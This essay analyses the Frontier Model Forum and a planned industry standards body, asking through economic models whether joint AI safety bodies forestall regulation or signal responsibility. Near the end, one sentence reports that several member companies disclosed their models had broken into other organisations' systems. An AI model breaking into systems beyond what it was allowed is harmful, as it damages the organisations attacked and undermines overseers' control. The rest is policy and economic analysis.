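# Do joint AI safety bodies make AI safer, or manage regulation? The Frontier Model Forum and its successors

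## The Frontier Model Forum and the dispute about its purpose

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit body through which competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and chiefly on the danger that such models will help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount serious cyberattacks. The Forum writes guidance for developers, runs working groups, helps fund outside research and relays threat warnings between members. It is not a regulator, and its published mandates give it no power to license, inspect or punish companies.

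People have disagreed about the Forum's purpose since its first day. The founders described a body for the "safe and responsible development" of frontier models. That afternoon, Confino (2023) called it a trade organization in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, a report for the business magazine Fortune whose headline included the words "the first true A.I. lobby".

### What the founders announced

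In their joint launch announcement, which Anthropic (2023) published, the four companies gave the Forum these aims:

1. to advance safety research, including independent and standardised tests of what models can do;
2. to identify good practice in building and releasing models, and to help the public understand the technology;
3. to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
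4. to support uses of AI against large social problems, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The founding companies promised that in its first year the Forum would develop a public library of tests and benchmarks and a secure way for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. They also promised to appoint an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design.

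The Frontier Model Forum has since dropped the fourth aim, and its *Our mission* now lists three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. That aim had the least to do with safety and the most to do with good news about AI, so dropping it makes the Forum look a little more like a safety body and less like a showcase for AI. The Forum's current description of its governance names an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of member representatives, but does not mention an advisory board.

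The Forum also changed its definition of a frontier model, which decides who may join. At launch, a frontier model had to exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, no model on the market could do. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition loose to admit more of the firms that could contribute.

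The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires more than technical capability for admission. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. A developer with no safety process would fail these conditions on paper, but they apply to admission and set no penalty for a member that later slackens.

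The founders launched the Forum while legislators in the United States and Europe were still deciding how far to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invited "regulatory interventions" by governments at a Senate hearing. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI safety from Amazon, Meta, the start-up Inflection and the Forum's four founders, who launched the Forum five days later. The institutions of the European Union were then negotiating the AI Act, a binding law on which they reached agreement that December. The timing fits the view that the Forum was meant to manage regulation. It fits the view that the Forum was meant to make AI safer nearly as well, since governments were pressing the companies for safety work in those weeks, and the founders offered the Forum as a support to public efforts such as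 the G7's talks on AI.

### Legal form, money and control

The Forum states on its mission page that it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, which refers to the section of the US tax code that exempts business leagues. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest, and it counts trade associations among them. A business league must aim to improve conditions for a whole line of business, not perform services for particular members. Fortune's label was therefore correct as a matter of tax law.

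A trade association is almost entirely free to lobby. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), a charity under section 501(c)(3) may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not campaign in elections, while a trade association may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. According to an archived IRS page, a business league may even lobby as its sole activity, provided that the lobbying furthers its exempt purpose. A league that lobbies may have to tell its members what share of their dues it spent on lobbying, or else pay a tax on that amount.

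Despite this freedom, the Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying". Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 allows a partial check. In a copy on Siviq, a website that republishes such filings, the Forum ticked a box about in-house lobbying. According to *Form 990 Article Series 03*, by the accountants at JMCO, an organisation may tick this box if it spent $2,000 or less on lobbying by its own staff and nothing on any other kind. The IRS exempts organisations within that limit from the duty to notify members. So the Forum spent at most $2,000 on lobbying in its first year, and possibly nothing.

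That is good evidence for the narrow claim, but only for one year, and it doesn't show much beyond that claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists comments to federal agencies and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Some of this would count as lobbying on the wide definition that Mark Fagan, who lectures on public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, gave Confino, which can include any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking. The members also remain free to lobby in their own names and with their own money, so a joint body that abstains gives up very little. It is hard to infer much from the Forum's legal form, because the founders did not accept the cap on lobbying that charity status would have brought, but the Forum appears not to have used the freedom they kept.

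Members' fees fund the Forum, and the sums are small. The return shows $2 million in dues for the first year, of which the Forum spent about $1.03 million, including $402,000 on pay, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. This partly reflects a slow start, since Meserole arrived in October 2023 and the first employee under him in March 2024, and a new body needs lawyers to draft its rules. The 16% spent on advertising is harder to explain, and the return does not show what the Forum advertised. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts revenue for the 2025 fiscal year at $3 million, by which time there were six members. If members pay equal shares, both totals come to $500,000 a firm.

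For companies of this size that is a trifling fee, and a careless developer could pay it as easily as a careful one. The budget understates what members put in, however. It leaves out the time of the staff whom they send to working groups, and it leaves out the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot for outside researchers to which the four founders and several philanthropies contributed. (The first tax return shows no grants; another organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at that stage.)

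The firms that fund the Forum also choose its board. According to the return, each voting member may appoint one director. Of the six board members in the annual report, four have titles in policy or in public or global affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft appointed its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon appointed a director from its cloud business. None has a research title. This supports the suspicion that the Forum exists to deal with governments. However, agreeing on common practice among rivals is also largely policy work, and the Forum's biology group, for example, brings in biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms.

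On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google, also founders of the Forum, on a second body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its main task, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), would be to set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. The companies at first wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By late September they planned to go ahead without it and launch by early 2027, The Information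 reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Meta, a member of the Forum, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The dispute about the Forum's purpose applies even more strongly to the proposed body, because a standards authority could end up doing work that legislators might otherwise give to a public agency.

### Two meanings of "preemption"

Arguments about these bodies often turn on the word "preemption", which has two unrelated meanings.

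The first is heading off regulation. Companies act voluntarily, and lawmakers or the public then feel less need for a binding law. This is difficult to prove, because the result is a bill that never appears or is weaker than it would have been.

The second is federal override, in which Congress passes a law that cancels state laws on the same matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to legislate on deployment. It would also have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The pair later introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state laws permanently, according to thezvi's AI newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, though he warned that he had not yet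 read the full bill.

The two can conflict. A company that wants to head off regulation hopes that Congress will do nothing, while one that wants federal override needs Congress to act and may have to accept federal duties, such as those audits, in return. Support for override is therefore poor evidence that a firm opposes all binding rules, as is inaction by Congress that anyone obtained an override. A firm may also want both at different times, or want a weak federal law because it would cancel stronger state ones.

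### Four views of what joint bodies are for

One view is that companies set up joint safety bodies to head off legislation by persuading legislators that the industry has safety under control. A second is that members use the bodies to show officials, customers and their own staff that they are responsible developers. A third is that members use them to shape the rules, so that any eventual law or standard suits them and burdens their competitors more. Defenders hold that the bodies do real safety work that every developer needs but none would fund alone.

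A single Forum document can serve several purposes at once. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on the point at which a model's biological capabilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. A developer outside the Forum could adopt that threshold and become safer. The members could also use the brief to argue to legislators that no statute is necessary, or to persuade the public of their good character. If a regulator later copied the threshold into law, the members would already comply.

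Motive and effect are also separate questions. A company might pay for a test of dangerous capabilities purely for appearances, and the test might still work. Sincere safety staff might publish excellent guidance that unintentionally reduces the pressure on a parliament that was about to act. In 2023, for example, Fagan assumed that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, but he still expected lawmakers to use the Forum because the companies know things about their models that regulators do not. He thought it was the policymaker's job to prevent undue influence.

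Outsiders cannot know the motives of the six companies, which may differ. Conduct is easier to check, but it helps settle the dispute only where the four views predict different conduct. All four are compatible with a founding date in the summer of 2023, and all four predict published reports. Better evidence comes from what members do when it goes against their interests, or when nobody is looking.

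| View | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading off law | Joint activity rises and falls with the threat of law; members resist binding rules | Activity holds steady when no law is in prospect; members back rules that bind them |
| Signalling responsibility | The work is visible and cheap | Members bear costs that a careless firm would refuse, or do useful work out of sight |
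| Shaping the rules | Members back laws that burden rivals more than themselves | Members back laws whose costs fall mainly on them |
| Real safety work | Outsiders can use the output; the work goes on without an audience | Only members benefit; the work stops when attention moves elsewhere |

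## The view that joint safety bodies head off regulation

Critics made this charge on the day the Forum launched. The Financial Times reported that AI sceptics saw the body as a way for its four founders to avoid stronger government regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and an expert on large language models, said in that report that "the regulation needs to come externally" and that she wanted government, as the people's representative, to "constrain what these corporations can do".

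Bender also objected to the companies' choice of risks. In her view, the fear that "machines will come alive and take over" distracts people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. If she is right, the Forum could delay laws on matters it does not work on, because a legislature that spends its time on bioweapons has less left for data protection, and this would be true even if the Forum's own work on bioweapons were excellent.

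A week later Rumman Chowdhury, who headed Humane Intelligence and held a fellowship at Harvard, gave an interview to the American business programme Marketplace, *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). She said that treating the builders of AI models as the best judges of their harms was "as if you're asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change". She accepted that companies need a place to test, experiment and share good practice, but she did not want it to depend on the goodwill of their chief executives. She preferred the design of Meta's Oversight Board, which deals with the company's content moderation. A trust pays the board's members, and its decisions are enforceable, whereas the Forum is funded by its members and cannot punish them. Chowdhury still thought the Forum a step in the right direction, provided that governments and civil society could soon join.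 Three years later, membership is still limited to developers of frontier models.

In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, a report for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines, sanctions or prosecutions. She, too, thought it was a start, but far short of government oversight.

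Other critics of self-regulation took the dangers of frontier AI seriously, whereas Bender thinks the fear of them is a distraction. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, then argued that the turmoil had "highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation". Its writers had contributed to the July 2023 white paper that introduced the term "frontier" AI. The episode concerned one company's board, so it provides little direct evidence about joint bodies, but it weakened the general case for trusting developers to govern themselves.

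The complaint that the Forum is only symbolic is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it holds up laws. A symbolic body could still hold up a law if legislators or voters mistook it for an effective one, or if it made a law harder to pass in some other way. If the Forum does make the companies safer, it is not obvious that the public loses when a law never passes. Economists who study pollution have worked on this question since the 1990s.

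### How voluntary measures can stop a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated a public campaign for a law much as economists treat a new competitor considering entering a market. Organising, hiring experts and lawyers, and winning over legislators is expensive, so campaigners will do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Firms move first, and by restraining themselves they can change what the campaigners stand to gain.

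Let B be what the law is worth to the public, V what the firms' voluntary measures are worth, and K the cost of campaigning. The measures are already in place when the public decides whether to campaign, so the law would add only B − V. The public campaigns if B − V is greater than K. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by making V slightly greater than B − K, and they gain by doing so if the measures cost them less than the law would.

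Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to the public and cost firms 80, and that campaigning for it would cost the public 30. Without voluntary measures, the public campaigns, wins the law and ends up with 100 − 30 = 70. Now suppose that the firms adopt such measures, which are worth 71 to the public and cost the firms 45. A law would then add only 29, which is less than the 30 a campaign would cost, so the public does not campaign. The public ends up with 71 instead of 70, and the firms spend 45 instead of 80.

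Both sides are better off because nobody had to pay for the fight and because, in this example, the measures are a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. But the public gains 1, while the firms gain 35. The firms gain more because they move first, know what a campaign would cost, and have no reason to offer more than the minimum that prevents it. So a critic can complain that the firms kept nearly all the savings, even when the public has lost nothing.

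A company usually keeps out a competitor by making entry unprofitable, as when a manufacturer builds spare capacity so that a newcomer would lose money. Maxwell and colleagues point out that firms trying to head off regulation instead overinvest to make the "rival", here the public, better off. In the worked example, a campaign would still leave the public with 70, as it would if the firms had done nothing. The public doesn't campaign because the firms' measures already give it 71.

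The model also explains why firms would want a joint body for this purpose. Suppose that five equal firms share the measures worth 71, so that each spends 9. If one drops out, the measures are worth only about 57, the remaining gain from a law rises to about 43, and a campaign starts. The law then costs the firm that left 16, more than the 9 it would have spent by staying. If the five had instead adopted measures worth 90, one could have dropped out without starting a campaign, since the other four would still provide 72. A joint body can track who is contributing, but this reasoning gives its members no cause to do much more than is needed to prevent a campaign, because the excess would give each of them a reason to drop out.

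### When the public loses

Heading off a law does not by itself harm the public. If the public has accurate beliefs and a fixed cost of campaigning, it will campaign for the law whenever it would be worse off without it. Heading off a law can still harm the public in two main ways.

The public may overrate the measures. If it believes they are worth 71 when they are really worth 20, it does not campaign, and it ends up with 20 instead of the 70 a campaign would have left it. Firms that offer the bare minimum leave the public only 1 better off than a campaign would, so an overestimate of more than 1 is enough to leave it worse off. With AI the risk of error is considerable, because outsiders can rarely inspect a company's safety tests. For example, PYMNTS reported that, according to observers, many of the practices promised in the White House commitments of July 2023 already existed at the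 companies. A promise to continue a practice adds nothing to the public's safety, but people who take it for a new measure may feel less need for a law.

The joint body may also raise the cost of campaigning. If the cost rises from 30 to 60, measures worth 41 are enough to prevent a campaign, because the remaining gain of 59 is less than the cost. The public then has 41, which is 29 less than the 70 it could have had from a campaign at the original cost. Anyone who takes the new cost as given will miss this loss, because a campaign at that cost would leave the public with only 40, which makes 41 look like a small improvement.

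Lower odds of success have the same effect as higher costs. If a campaign costs 30 and has an even chance of producing a law, it is worthwhile for the public only if the remaining gain from the law is more than 60, just as it would be if the campaign cost 60 and was sure to succeed. Lobbying that makes legislators less receptive therefore lets firms offer less.

| Case | Cost of campaigning | Measures believed to be worth | Measures really worth | Public ends with | Compared with winning the law at a cost of 30 |
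|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign and law | 30 | none | none | 70 | 0 |
| Honest measures | 30 | 71 | 71 | 71 | +1 |
| Overrated measures | 30 | 71 | 20 | 20 | −50 |
| Dearer campaigning | 60 | 41 | 41 | 41 | −29 |

A body like the Forum could make it harder to campaign for stricter rules, more plausibly through its technical authority than through its lobbying, on which it spent at most $2,000 in its first year. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer on lobbying, told Confino that "regulators will always be behind" because outsiders do not know how a company built its model or what data went into it. Campaigners are even further behind. When the leading developers agree on one technical position, anyone who wants a stricter rule has to find experts able to dispute it, and many of the best-informed experts work for those developers.

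But a joint body can also make campaigning for a law cheaper. The Forum's brief on when a biological capability calls for stronger safeguards is public, so a campaigner could copy its threshold into a draft bill and point out that the industry had already accepted it. If the cost of campaigning fell from 30 to 10, the firms in the example would need measures worth more than 90 to prevent a law. It is hard to say which effect is larger for the Forum, and it probably varies by document.

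The example also assumes that "the public" acts as one person. Real campaigns fall to particular groups, which may count only part of the benefit. Suppose the groups able to campaign would get half of the law's value but bear the whole cost of 30. Measures worth 41 would then be enough to satisfy them, because their half of the remaining 59 is 29.5, which is less than the cost of campaigning. The public as a whole would get 41 instead of the 70 that the law would have left after costs, a loss of 29, even though nobody had made a mistake or made campaigning more expensive. This matters for AI because the people whom a pandemic or a large cyberattack would harm are mostly unorganised, whereas the developers are few, rich and already members of a joint body.

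Delays in regulation can also harm the public. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. In a slow-moving industry, a delay of a few years may be acceptable in return for those savings, but AI developers release more capable models every few months. If the value of a law rose from 100 to 150 while the voluntary measures stayed at 71, the law would add 79 and be well worth campaigning for, but legislators might need two years to pass it. Until then, the public would have only the old measures. To prevent this, the firms would have to raise their standards as fast as the danger grew.

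### Agreements made under threat

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the firms act alone. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) adds a regulator that negotiates with a firm, or with a representative of a whole industry, over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a rule. An earlier paper by Segerson and Miceli, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), explains that both sides might prefer a deal because it can leave a firm free to find the cheapest method and can save the cost of administering a law.

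Suppose the same law would be worth 100 to the public and cost firms 80, and the legislature has a one-half chance of passing it without a campaign that anyone must pay for. If the talks fail, the expected cost to firms is 40 and the expected public gain is 50. The firms will therefore accept any agreement that costs them less than 40, and the regulator will accept any agreement worth more than 50 to the public. Since measures worth 71 cost the firms 45, they might be able to provide measures worth 65 for just under 40. The deal will then be worth between 50 and 65 to the public, depending on who bargains better.

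If a law is certain, the firms will pay up to 80 for a voluntary agreement and the regulator should insist on one worth at least 100, so the two sides can agree only if the voluntary route is cheaper than the legal one. If the probability of a law falls to one in ten, the firms will pay no more than 8 and the regulator should accept anything worth more than 10. The agreement therefore shrinks as a law becomes less likely.

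Each of these models fits a different part of what AI companies have done. The White House commitments of July 2023 resemble a negotiated agreement, since a government announced them and could press for more. The Forum resembles unilateral action, because its members wrote its rules and no official had a vote. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has moved from negotiated agreement towards unilateral action, now that its sponsors intend to launch it without federal oversight. On this reasoning, the public loses from that change, because no one is left to negotiate on its behalf for more than the minimum.

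Critics who campaign for binding rules may be responsible for many of the voluntary measures even if they never get a law, because in both models firms act only under the threat of one. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018), a review of research on the subject, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. If they are right, a government that wants the Forum to succeed should keep a credible bill in reserve, because promising not to regulate would remove the companies' main reason to restrain themselves.

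### Does a threat of law produce voluntary action?

The view that joint safety bodies head off regulation is correct only if firms restrain themselves because they fear a law and that restraint then reduces the demand for one.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the first part with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They treated rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation, and found that it led firms to release less. This is decent evidence, since it concerns what firms did and not what they promised. But membership is an imperfect measure of the threat. People who join conservation groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, and a firm might cut releases to please them rather than to avoid regulation. Chowdhury made a similar point about AI, saying that companies want to reduce harm because people don't want to use harmful products.

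For the Forum, the evidence on this point is mostly about timing. Bloomberg's *AI Leaders Create Industry Watchdog as Government Scrutiny Grows* (2023) described the founders as facing calls for guardrails. Slashdot's *Top Tech Companies Form Group Seeking To Control AI* (2023) reproduced the opening of a Financial Times report, which set the launch against growing "public anxiety and regulatory scrutiny". OODA Loop, a technology news site, noted that voluntary guardrails were arriving before a push for binding legislation that it expected from American and European lawmakers that autumn. This timing is what the model predicts, though it fits a sincere safety effort nearly as well. The OODA Loop report also described the Forum as a body that would work with policymakers on ways to regulate AI, which seems at odds with an aim of preventing regulation.

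### Does voluntary action reduce the demand for law?

The best evidence on whether voluntary measures can head off regulation comes from experiments by three Stanford researchers, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They hypothesized that firms can use modest voluntary restraints to avoid stricter public rules. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explained that firms try to convince citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves, so that heavy regulation looks unnecessary. He suggested that stock exchanges do something similar with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast.

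The researchers ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, the American bird conservation society. They tested how a voluntary environmental programme by firms affected people's desire for government regulation. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to the legal scholars Dana and Nadler (2019), who studied the same question in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

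Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. The result for activists is surprising, because one might expect committed conservationists to be the hardest to satisfy with a modest offer. The result for officials matters most in practice, because a law can fail when a few of them lose interest, whatever voters think.

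These results don't prove that people overrate voluntary measures. A respondent might think that a strict rule would do some good but would also raise prices or eliminate jobs. Once firms have solved part of the problem, the remaining good may no longer outweigh those harms, so the respondent could reasonably want the rule less. Another respondent might assume that a modest programme achieves more than it does. Both would give the same answer in the experiment. In the worked example, the drop in support is consistent with both the honest measures worth 71 and the overrated ones worth 20. Dana and Nadler add that although self-regulation may save transaction costs, its benefits might be smaller than those of government regulation, and depend on the initiative being genuine rather than greenwashing, a show of environmental virtue.

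The results also may not carry over fully to AI, mainly because some major developers are missing from its joint bodies. Neither Meta nor Elon Musk's xAI was among the Forum's founders, as Harrison Dupré noted in her report on the launch. Meta has since joined, but the Forum's 2025 annual report lists six members, none of them xAI or a Chinese developer. The Standards Authority would start with only three companies, and without Meta. If AI resembles the environmental cases, joint bodies with such gaps should reduce the demand for law less than a body that covered the whole industry. This gives members a political reason, besides any concern for safety, to recruit the companies that haven't joined.

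The subject matter differs too, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Most people have some idea of what it means for a factory to stop using a harmful chemical, but few could say what a test for biological capabilities involves, or whether a company learned anything from running one. Without that knowledge, some people may trust the label "safety", while others may suspect a trick. The possible harms also differ. A voter may accept a voluntary programme that leaves some litter on a beach but reject one that leaves a small chance of a man-made pandemic.

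Answers given in an experiment may also be a poor guide to a political fight that lasts for years. Bender's reply to the companies' announcement appeared the same day in a leading financial newspaper. Critics can remind legislators of what a voluntary body lacks, and can do so again after each accident at a member company. However, most voters never read such replies, and officials hear from companies far more often than from critics such as Bender.

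An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by describing a joint AI safety body to legislators' staff and varying whether all the leading developers belonged, whether a critic had responded, and whether an outside auditor had confirmed that the members kept their promises. If support for a binding law fell by the same amount with and without the auditor's confirmation, that would suggest staff were responding more to the announcement than to the safety work behind it.

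## The view that joint safety bodies are a signal of responsibility

People who are reassured when companies announce a joint safety body are treating the announcement as evidence that those companies are responsible. It is evidence only if careful developers are more likely to join than careless ones. If both would join just as readily, officials, customers and job applicants can't use membership to tell them apart, even if the careful ones are sincere.

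Critics usually state this view as an accusation of public relations, and Harrison Dupré's phrase "mostly symbolic" is a mild version. A signal of responsibility can be useful even when a firm sends it for its own benefit. A developer that handles dangerous models well has good reason to want people to know it, and if the public can tell that developer from the others, customers and officials can favour it. The public is worse off when careless firms can gain the same reputation just as easily.

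### What a regulator can learn from talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly help or hurt the sender, it binds no one and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can be useful but do not reliably lead people to good outcomes, though some economists dismiss them as worthless and others assume they do reliably work. In the paper's example, Sally applies to a company, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one easy job and does not know how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, Rayco can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. If instead the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor her performance, Sally will want that job and claim high ability whether or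 not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

The claim "We develop AI responsibly" resembles the second case, since every developer wants officials to believe it. A company's warning that a foreign hacking group is attacking its models is closer to the first, because the company and the government both want the group stopped.

Most of what an industry body tells a regulator is partly informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's, and finds that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

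Suppose that the risk from a new model is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The industry body knows the risk, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk, while the industry body wants them 0.1 looser. If the risk is 0.6, the regulator wants a strictness of 0.6 and the industry body wants 0.5.

The body cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed every report, the body would report 0.5 when the risk was 0.6. If the regulator expected this and added 0.1 to every report, the body would report 0.4, and the regulator would have to add more.

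A vaguer report can be credible. Let the body say only whether the risk is below or above some cut-off, c. A regulator who hears "below" picks the middle of the lower range, c/2, and one who hears "above" picks the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the body to be honest on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two reports when the risk is exactly c. Its preferred strictness at that point, c − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

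c − 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.7.

The regulator then sets 0.35 if the body says "below" and 0.85 if it says "above". If the risk is 0.6, the body wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully says "below". If the risk is 0.75, the body wants 0.65. It can't understate the risk by just a little, and 0.85 is closer to what it wants than 0.35, so it truthfully says "above".

If the gap in aims is a, the cut-off is 0.5 + 2a. With a gap of 0.2 it rises to 0.9, and with a gap of 0.25 it reaches 1, so the body would say "below" whatever it knew and the regulator would learn nothing. Dean's (2017) lecture notes on the same model, *Cheap Talk*, give a general formula, which implies that a third message is possible only when the gap is smaller than about 0.083. With a gap of 0.1, the body can do no better than report "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". Even this two-way report helps the regulator,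 cutting its typical error (the root mean square) to 0.18, from 0.29 when it has no report and always chooses 0.5.

The message "below 0.7" covers everything from no risk to a serious one, so it lowers the regulator's estimate of the risk only from 0.5 to 0.35, while "above 0.7" raises it from 0.5 to 0.85. A regulator who thinks that the industry wants looser rules should therefore pay more attention to its warnings than to its reassurances. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) solves the model for a sender who leans the other way, as an industry body might if strict rules would burden its competitors more. The cut-off is then 0.3, and the reassurance becomes the more informative message. So the regulator needs to know which way the body leans, and this is not obvious for the Forum, whose members disagree about regulation.

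The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) found that a longer exchange can leave the parties better off for gaps between 0.125 and about 0.35, so repeated meetings between the Forum and officials might convey more than its publications do. Comparisons can also be credible where absolute claims are not. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one it sells, and so can be believed about which is better. An industry body might be credible when it says that tests for biological risk matter more than tests for cyber risk, even if nobody should trust its estimate of either. This fails if the body wants officials to look at one danger rather than another, which is what Bender alleges about the fear of runaway machines.

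A joint body can also reduce what a regulator learns. When two well-informed parties report separately, the regulator can compare their accounts and, if they disagree, respond in a way that is bad for both. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains that this can make honesty worthwhile for both parties if their biases are small relative to the range of possible responses. If several developers agree on a common position first, the regulator has only one account. How much less the regulator learns depends on how much the developers know about one another's models. The loss is smaller when members also speak for themselves, as the Forum's members do.

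### Acts that a careless firm would not copy

A firm may be able to prove through its actions that it is responsible, even when its word is not enough. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence modelled workers who use education to prove their ability to employers. In Sobel's summary, able workers find education easier, so they get enough of it that less able workers do not think it worth copying them, and employers can then safely pay educated workers more.

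Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to any AI developer. A safety measure costs a careful developer 4, because it already does most of what the measure requires, and a careless one 15, because it would have to change how it operates. The careful firm would gain 6 by adopting the measure and the careless firm would lose 5, so only the careful firm adopts it, and observers can infer that it is careful. But if joining a joint safety body costs either firm 1, both gain 9 by joining, so both join, and observers can't use membership to tell them apart.

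The size of the cost matters less than how much it differs between the firms. If a measure costs both firms 8, both adopt it, and if it costs both 12, neither does. Sobel mentions one exception, in connection with advertising: simply burning money can be informative. This could happen if a careless firm valued trust less because it expected to be found out soon. If trust were worth only 3 to that firm, an expense of 5 would deter it but not the careful firm.

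A firm will also signal only if people do not already trust it. Suppose full trust is worth 10 to a developer, and the benefit of the doubt that the public gives every developer is worth 7. A careful firm that spent 4 to earn full trust would end up with 6, so it would not signal. If a run of accidents cut the benefit of the doubt to 3, signalling would become worthwhile. Costly signals should therefore appear after trust has fallen. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all members of the Forum, each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two of the costliest acts by developers followed that autumn. But the accidents were also evidence of real danger, so a firm that cared only about safety would have acted at about the same time.

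In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applied this thinking to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

- A firm or government ties its hands when it makes a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test its models.
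- It sinks costs when it pays at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- It takes on instalment costs when it commits itself to paying later, as with continuing verification of its systems.
- It takes on reducible costs when it pays up front but can recover the money over time, as with research into models whose workings people can interpret.

CSET's definition is looser than Spence's because it requires a signal to be costly for the sender, but not costlier for a careless sender. Any rich company can build a test facility, whether it is careful or not. The definition also depends on somebody penalizing a firm that backs down. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may view these costs differently from governments, and that some things officials regard as a sacrifice may be good publicity for a company.

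### One statement, several audiences

A safety announcement also reaches investors, staff, customers and rivals, and a company may want each of them to believe something different. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modelled a sender who can speak to two audiences separately or together, and found that a public claim can be credible even when the sender would lie to either audience in private.

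Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is dangerously capable or ordinary. Investors reward capability, and regulators restrict dangerous models. If the developer convinces investors that the model is capable, it gains 5 if that is true and 3 if it is false. If regulators restrict the model, the developer loses 2 if the model is dangerous, since it would have taken some of the precautions anyway, and 4 if it is ordinary. In private, the developer would tell investors that the model was capable and regulators that it was ordinary, whatever the truth, so neither would learn anything. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If the model is dangerous, the developer gains 5 − 2 = 3 by saying so. If the model is ordinary, it would lose 4 − 3 = 1 by claiming danger. So it tells the truth in both cases. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

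This balance fails if the reward for fooling investors rises from 3 to 6, because a developer with an ordinary model gains 2 by calling it dangerous. Every developer then makes the claim, and investors learn nothing from it. That weakens the earlier argument that industry warnings deserve more weight than reassurances, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that it has built something powerful.

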